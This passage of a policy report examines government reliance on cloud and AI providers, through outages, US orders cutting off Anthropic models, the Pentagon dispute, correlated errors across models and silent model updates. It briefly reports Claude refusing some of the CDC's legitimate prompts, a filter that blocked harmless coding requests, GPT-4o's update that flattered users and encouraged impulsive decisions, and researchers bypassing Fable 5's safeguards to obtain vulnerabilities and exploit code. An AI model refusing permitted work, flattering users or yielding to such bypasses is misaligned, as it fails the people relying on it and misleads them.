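| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | No help to a service that relied on Front Door | Enough, if users could reach it without Front Door |
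| Azure AI services, September 2026 | Enough, if the tool could switch regions | Enough, if the department had already tested the model there |

The AWS failure is the best argument for a second region. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel in other regions. One data-analysis service rejected some users in every region because a defect sent part of its log-in check to Virginia. A department might have lost that hour and a half if it had to sign in and start its backup by hand, but noticed very little if the backup was already running.

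During the Azure failure, an application could be running normally in two regions and still be unreachable, because Front Door, the entry point to both, had failed. The Government Digital Service says it runs critical services in several locations (Parallel Parliament, *Government Digital Service*, 2025). That is sensible, but it only helps against faults confined to one location. Microsoft's control portal had a separate way in and switched to it at 17:26, well before Front Door recovered, while parts of the portal without an alternative kept failing. Microsoft has since built a separate set of Front Door servers for its most important services, running on settings that are a day old. The delay gives Microsoft time to catch a bad change before it reaches both sets.

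Neither kind of redundancy protects against a failure like CrowdStrike's, because the fault came with software that customers had installed on their own machines. A spare data centre would not have helped a benefits office whose staff could not start their desktop computers. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so a backup on a different operating system would have kept working, as would one with different security software.

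### Large providers and state-run data centres

Despite these failures, one can argue that governments would do worse on their own, because large cloud companies can afford more engineers, spare equipment and testing than almost any department. South Korea's experience supports this argument.

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a state data centre that ran systems for much of the government. The centre had decided to move its lithium batteries to the basement because it recognised they were a fire risk. State auditors found that unregistered subcontractors did the work without fully cutting the power, and presumed that sparks between the battery racks started the fire (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). Five months before the fire, an official at the centre had turned down a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security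 zone (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026).

The fire affected 709 systems, and the government needed 95 days to restore them all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. It disrupted postal services, mobile identity cards and crematorium bookings. The fire destroyed 96 systems outright, none of which had a disaster-recovery system, as The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported. One was the shared drive where officials kept their work, which held 858 terabytes of data and had no backup.

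The centre had also never set target recovery times for its systems. After the fire, it began recovery with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four weeks. The auditors put the total damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion.

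A service whose only downtime was the full AWS outage in October would still have been available for 99.8% of the year, compared with 92.3% for a Korean system that was down for four weeks. AWS would have to fail for that long 46 times in a year to cause as much downtime as the Korean failure. The Korean government's systems had already had a big failure in November 2023, when a fault in state network equipment affected 189 of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings*.

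This comparison covers only bad events, so it doesn't show how reliable cloud companies or state data centres are on average. Korea is also close to a worst case. A government with a live second copy of its important systems in another city could have had the same fire and lost hours instead of weeks. But the case suggests that moving systems into public ownership would not remove concentration risk, since the Korean state owned the building and hundreds of its systems still failed together.

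Large providers probably have less downtime on average, and their failures in these cases were far shorter, but each failure can affect more organizations at once. The Korean fire mainly hit one country's government, and private companies could still help. For example, the national disease-control agency moved its most urgent reports to a telephone hotline and collected others through commercial web forms until its own system returned in late October. When a global cloud provider fails, the outage can take down a department, the contractor that normally repairs its systems and the commercial service its staff would have used in the meantime.

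Agencies need different preparations for outages that affect many systems and outages that last a long time. In an outage as long as the AWS one, the invented benefits agency would lose a working day and have 7,200 cases waiting, well within its limit of 60,000. It would need only a manual procedure and some overtime, provided that its phones and case files did not depend on the same provider. Four weeks without the case summariser would leave 144,000 cases waiting, and ordinary overtime would not clear them quickly.

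## Access ended by a government or by the provider

When a government or a provider ends access on purpose, there is no fault for engineers to fix, as there is in an outage, so the customer has to wait for someone to change the decision. The US government made several such decisions in 2025 and 2026. One cut off customers around the world from two AI models on a Friday evening, and another made the Pentagon remove a model it had built into its classified systems.

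### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cyber-security.

At 5:21 pm in Washington that Friday, 10:21 pm in London, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers had no advance notice and learned of the order from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*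 (2026), issued the same evening. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of them.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, although a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Most of what is known about the reasons comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at this kind of work than any other model, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards could have been serious.

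Anthropic objected that this hole was small. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. It also argued that no provider can make a model fully resistant to such tricks, so recalling models on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a less sympathetic cyber-security researcher, who said that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

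Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. Even if the tests were accurate, they covered only the bypass in the Amazon report. Officials may have been more worried about the next bypass, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the order.

The legal basis also has to be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, usually naming specific buyers. An order covering every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented. A foreign government that relied on the models would have had no decision addressed to it and no published reasons to contest.

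Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but only on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, including many public bodies, had to wait longer.

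The model also returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The filter blocked it more than 99% of the time, but also stopped more harmless coding and debugging requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. A department that had tested Fable 5 in early June would have had to repeat some of those tests in July. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Noqta (2026), a regional technology site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

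Hardly any public service can have depended on a model that had been out for three days, and any that did could have gone back to Opus 4.8. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how well governments would cope with losing a model. It is much better evidence about how much notice they would get, because the procedure would not have given customers more time even if the order had covered every Claude model. The US government's delay of an OpenAI release that summer was milder still.

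Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If providers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers. The U.S. government would then face less pressure to lift the order, because foreign governments waiting for access would no longer have millions of Americans pushing for the same thing.

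### How the Pentagon came to ban its own supplier

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through its contractors' platforms. In July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for defence work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

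That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) give this sequence for what followed:

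| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he will designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
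| 27 February, 3:47 pm | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth announces the designation and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic |
| 2 March | Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, completes a four-page memo justifying the designation |
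| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation; Anthropic receives his letter the next day |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" to agreeing a contract |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | The California court suspends all the measures |

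Trump posted more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, and the written reasons came three days after the announcement. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the US had never before designated an American company this way.

### Two courts, two answers

Two courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

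The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

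The judges disagreed about what a supply chain risk is. The 2018 law covers a supplier that might sabotage, manipulate or extract data from a system in order to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that words such as "manipulate" and "deny" don't imply a bad motive, so it had to consider only what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deception. Henderson wrote that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed in support of Anthropic.

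The litigation also raised the factual question of whether Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation. In March Michael told the California court that this was reasonably likely. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that once it hands over a finished model it can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, change it or shut it down. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. The appeals court's majority still gave weight to the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

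These positions can be reconciled, because a model's training or built-in filters can cause it to refuse a request without anyone at the company taking any action. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian agency that handles American public health emergencies, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A public body can find such refusals in advance by testing the model on its real work.

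On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. For now, the restrictions are much as MeriTalk described them after the first rulings in the spring. Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work, but contractors can use it elsewhere and other federal agencies can still buy it.

### Taking Claude out

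Civilian agencies began removing Claude within hours. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended it on USAi, its platform for offering AI models to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it for its staff. Over the next week the Treasury removed Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership called for firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on Monday 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A department that had already mapped its dependencies and alternatives would have had this information before the weekend.

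USAi made it easy for agencies to try several companies' models, which should reduce dependence on any one company. It also allowed one office to remove a model from all those agencies at once.

It is hard to tell how much work stopped, because the agencies were defending the ban in court and had little reason to describe any disruption it caused. Most were probably using Claude as an aid. At least one contractor replaced it with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The California court's injunction came after four weeks, and by then some agencies were looking at Anthropic's next model, Mythos. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were deploying an early version of it in the spring. NASA had cut off some access to Claude in February. *Feds want Mythos* (Kelley and DiMolfetta,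 2026) reports that in June other agencies also wanted the model but had no White House guidance on whether they could use it.

The Pentagon's own removal took about seven months:

- In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- On 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported.
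- On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved.
- On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Some systems switched later than the best-known one, Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. Michael said in September that Maven had switched "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of places where Claude was in use. It puts the overrun at about two months, though the dates suggest nearer five weeks. Contractors also had trouble replacing Claude. Their trade associations told the California court that members had to re-engineer products for the Pentagon and had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce.

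Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both men had reasons to call the change a success, and neither gave figures, but nobody has reported a failed operation. Michael also said that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, and would have been one even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

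A very large customer, with several rival suppliers eager for the work, needed seven months to remove one model. It kept using the old model during that time, which is probably the main reason nothing visibly broke. If the Pentagon had received the same notice as the civilian agencies, it would have lost Claude on its classified systems. It was still testing replacements more than three months after that cutoff would have taken effect.

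The invented benefits agency would cope much better with six months' notice than with none. If it lost its model on a Friday afternoon and needed three weeks to test another provider's model for the case summariser, the backlog would grow by 7,200 cases a day and reach 108,000 after 15 working days, nearly twice the agency's limit of 60,000. If the agency had already tested the second model and could switch over the weekend, it might have no backlog.

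### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions on a person can also cut off a service. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first person sanctioned was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally can't provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

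Microsoft disputed the wider story that grew out of this report. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. In both accounts, Khan lost access but the court as a whole did not. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether the company closed the account or the court did so at Microsoft's prompting.

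That may not have mattered much to the court. Its prosecutor had lost a basic working tool because of a decision by a government that isn't a member of the court, and wider sanctions could have reached everyone else there. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

### Who decided, and whether a second supplier would have helped

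| Case | Who decided | Notice to the user | Appeal open to the user | Would a second supplier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut to Americans | None | None; Anthropic negotiated | Yes, though an older Claude model was also available |
| Civilian agencies, February 2026 | The president | Hours at most | None in practice; Anthropic sued | Yes, if the agency had already tested its model |
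| Pentagon, 2026 | The Pentagon's own leadership | Six months | Not needed | Yes, the removal would have been quicker |
| Court prosecutor, 2025 | The US president, through sanctions | About three months from the sanctions order to the report | Ask Washington to lift the sanctions | Only if it was outside US reach |

Governments caused every sudden loss of access in the table. Anthropic didn't choose to cut off a public customer in any of these cases, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Claude was unsuitable. Providers do retire old models and change their terms, so one could still withdraw access for commercial reasons.

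Some details are reassuring for Britain. The June order left older models running, and the US lifted it within three weeks. American companies also have a reason to fight broad orders because they earn a great deal of revenue abroad. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A British benefits office is also a much less likely target than a court that has angered the White House.

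Worryingly few checks constrained the order. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter, without a public hearing and apparently without warning allies. Anthropic complied the same evening, as the law required, so a provider's goodwill would not have kept a foreign customer connected. American courts restrained the government in one of Anthropic's two cases, but the first court order took four weeks, and the company suing was American. It is doubtful that British oversight of providers could do anything about a foreign order, and a department can prepare for such an order much more easily than it can prevent one.

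A second American supplier would have covered the loss of Claude in both February and June. Orders have so far usually targeted a single company, which is a good reason to have one. Another American supplier would not have helped Khan, however, because sanctions bind every American company.

### Who should set the limits on use

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on the principle that elected leaders and the law decide how a country's armed forces fight. A company that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto that voters never gave it. Many people who dislike the ban would accept that principle. There was also a practical objection. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits, which a commander under attack would not have time to do.

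Anthropic based its argument on its knowledge of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" surveillance might include far more than legislators intended. The company said it had never objected to particular military operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its two limits.

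Much of this is a dispute about whether existing law is good enough. People who trust the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons will see Anthropic's limits as interference, while people who think the law is out of date will see them as one of the few checks left. The Pentagon could have protected its operations without settling that question, by declining the terms and buying from a rival. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The designation went much further, and if it stands, other suppliers will be more hesitant to put limits in a defence contract.

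The principle applies more strongly when a government has no alternative provider. If every capable provider banned the same lawful use, a few companies would in effect be making public policy. But a government with several acceptable suppliers can treat one company's limits as an ordinary contract term.

Civilian departments could face a less dramatic version of the same problem. Suppose the invented agency's provider changed its terms to forbid scoring benefit claims for fraud unless a person reviewed every score. The agency's investigators look at only 2% of cases, so it would have to stop using the tool or find staff to review the rest. Even if the rule were sensible, the agency would need to have read the existing terms before building the tool and to have a contract that gave it several months' notice of the change.

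## One model's errors across many public decisions

If a model misreads a rule, every office that relies on it for that rule can make the same mistake for weeks. Staff notice within minutes when a model goes offline or a government cuts off access to it, but a model that misreads a rule keeps answering, and the provider's status page and availability figures look normal.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

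Suppose a benefits service has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide 20 valid claims a day and wrongly refuse 2% of them. That makes 400 wrong refusals a day. If the errors are independent, one caseworker might overlook a payslip while another misreads a date. A second officer who looks at each refusal afresh, and is also wrong 2% of the time, would repeat only 8 of the 400.

Now suppose all 1,000 follow a model that applies every rule correctly except one. It counts a disabled child's allowance as household income, which changes the outcome of 2% of claims. The service is still 98% accurate and still wrongly refuses 400 people a day, but all 400 are now parents of disabled children, and it refuses every such parent who applies. If the officer handling the appeal uses the same model, all 400 refusals stand. Each caseworker sees an affected claim only about twice a week, too rarely to notice a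 pattern. The claimants may each think they are the only one, as many British sub-postmasters did when the Post Office blamed them for shortfalls in its faulty Horizon accounting system.

Real services fall somewhere between these two cases. Caseworkers share a manual and a training course, so a badly worded instruction can mislead all of them even without AI. A shared error is also easier to fix, because a single correction stops it everywhere and the service can then search its records for every claim the rule affected, which it can't do for 400 unrelated slips. The harm from a shared error therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone finds it.

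### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected change will make them all fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even without such a change.

In the model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The two human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

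Suppose two employers choose in turn from the same candidates, and each can use either human evaluators or a shared algorithm. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each employer should use whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used humans. The loss comes from the second hire, because an employer using the shared ranking takes the next name on the same list, with the same errors. If the list ranks a strong candidate too low, both employers may pass that person over, whereas an independent ranking would give the candidate another chance.

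The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
- The employer that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions hold in several, but not all, standard models of ranking errors. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, an employer can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The paradox also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. The losses can be small, such as about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave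 risk to overall welfare there.

The theorem fits a grant competition or a housing list better than a benefits office, because employers compete for the same few people, whereas approving one valid claim does not use up another. An independent second look is still valuable in a benefits office. If the shared model wrongly refused only 0.5% of valid claims, the service would make 100 wrong refusals a day instead of 400. After appeals, however, two independent people would leave 8 wrong refusals, while a model reviewing its own work would leave all 100. To beat the two people without independent review, the model would have to wrongly refuse fewer than one valid claim in 2,500. Having an independent person review the accurate model's refusals works best, leaving 2, but only if that person reads the claimant's documents rather than the model's summary.

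Average accuracy also doesn't show who the errors harm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. The paper tested whether systems built from shared components produce more of it, and found mixed results when the shared component was a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Two departments that adapt one model differently therefore won't necessarily fail the same people. But unlike a jobseeker, a benefits claimant who is rejected usually can't apply elsewhere.

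### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies would solve much of this problem if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on two public sets of exam-style results, one with 71 models answering 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. It compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because good models often agree by both being right. In the smaller group of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

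Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A department that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get errors that overlap more than those of two less accurate ones.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The models tested are also old, but newer studies using different tasks and later models have mostly found similar results.

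*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a task that comes closest to a public office's work. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models could not look up statutes. A well-built benefits tool would give the model the text of the rule, which should reduce errors but may not make the remaining ones less alike.

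Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

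k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, adding more models would never take the panel past about 2.6 votes. Human annotators were more independent, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

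In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. No system that picks one of those models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could have scored above 94.8%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, all of them were expected to fail together on only 2.3% of the problems, so a department that compares its models only in pairs can underestimate how often they will all be wrong. However, 17 problems is a small number, and newer models would probably solve some of them.

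Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy can matter more than diversity. They had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions and then simulated a job market. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company, although those models made more similar errors than a random mix. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Variety can lead to worse hires if it means using weaker models, so a department should not pick a poor second model just because it is different.

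### A second model as a check

How many wrong refusals would a second model catch? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim, and it works equally well for wrong refusals. If both checkers have the same error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is r, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

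p² + r × p(1 − p)

With independent errors, r is zero and only p² is left. Applied to the service with 20,000 valid claims a day and a 2% error rate, the formula gives:

| Correlation between the two checkers' errors | Wrong refusals a day that both make |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 204 |
| 1 (the same model twice) | 400 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). At that correlation, the second model would expose nearly three quarters of the wrong refusals. This check is well worth having, but it would miss 13 times as many wrong refusals as an independent officer would.

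Pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors in the study, even though it lowered the correlation. When verdicts were read from the models' internal activity, correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading that activity, shared errors rose slightly. These results may understate the benefit of pairing for a more accurate service, because the models in the study were wrong so often that about half of their shared errors would have happened by chance. At a 2% error rate, chance accounts for only 8 of the 106 shared errors in the table, so lowering the correlation would matter much more.

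A department can also choose models that work differently from one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' answers to everyday prompts and used the results to pick varied teams of five. Majority votes by those teams were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by equally capable teams. This improvement takes little effort, but the models' errors are still far from independent.

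A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one must then be wrong and a person can look at the case. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. One way to test models that agree is to ask each one opposite questions, such as whether a claimant's income is above the limit and whether it is at or below it. A model that answers yes to both has made an error, which anyone can see without knowing the right answer. But a model that consistently misunderstands how to count income will pass this test.

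People therefore have to check some of the cases on which the models agree. A random sample of 150 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one affected by a rule that matters in 2% of claims, but only a 14% chance if the rule matters in one claim in 1,000. Checking a few claims under every rule would find the rare errors much sooner and show that the mistakes under one rule are related.

### When the model changes without notice

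A department can test its model thoroughly and still end up with a shared error later. Providers update the models they host, the hardware and software that run them, and the *system prompt* (the standing instructions sent with each request). They can also route requests to different versions of a model. Any of these changes can alter the answers while the model's name stays the same.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this probably resulted from a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The update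 did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for this behaviour and launched anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Two days after the launch it changed the system prompt, and the next day it began fully restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

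If a benefits office's assistant had the same fault, it might agree with claimants who wrongly believed they could ignore a deadline. Those claimants would probably rate its answers highly in a satisfaction survey until they were penalized for missing the deadline.

Faults in the systems that run a model can last longer. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more in the last week. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models from 26 August to 5 September. Both bugs affected customers' own applications as well as Anthropic's, and the company said detailed reports from users helped it find them.

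If a fault like the longer one caused errors in 1% of the hypothetical benefits agency's case summaries, it would affect 200 cases a day, or about 4,400 over those 22 working days. A complete outage would delay more cases, but the agency would know which ones. After a silent fault, it might have to reopen all 440,000 cases from that period to find the affected ones.

A newer case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes meant to make the tool faster or less wordy. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The third told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard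 to distinguish from ordinary ones. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic reversed the third change after four days, but the first lasted nearly five weeks.

Customers who reached Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface (its API) were unaffected that time, so a department has good reason to rent a fixed version of a model and write its own instructions instead of buying a finished product that the provider keeps adjusting. This protection is only partial, since the 2025 bugs did reach the API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two were among the four Microsoft Azure services it followed.

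### Detecting a silent change

Most technical monitoring counts failed requests and slow responses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that this misses silent updates altogether, because wrong answers arrive as quickly as right ones. It recommends tracking patterns across answers, such as their length and similarity to earlier ones, and estimates that detection usually takes between a day and several weeks.

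Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes in a model. Their program sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. It records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, repeats this several times, and compares the averages with earlier ones. The test can detect a single small step of extra training, and running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output, and tests it on 131 services.

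An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but it can't show whether the change affects anyone's benefits. For that, a department needs a set of past claims with known correct decisions, which it runs through the live tool every night and again after every alarm. The tests have to suit the fault:

| Silent change | What would probably have detected it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic, April 2025 | Test conversations in which the user is wrong, scored on whether the model corrects them |
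| Bugs affect some Claude requests, August–September 2025 | The same test claims run many times a day, with staff complaints collected in one place |
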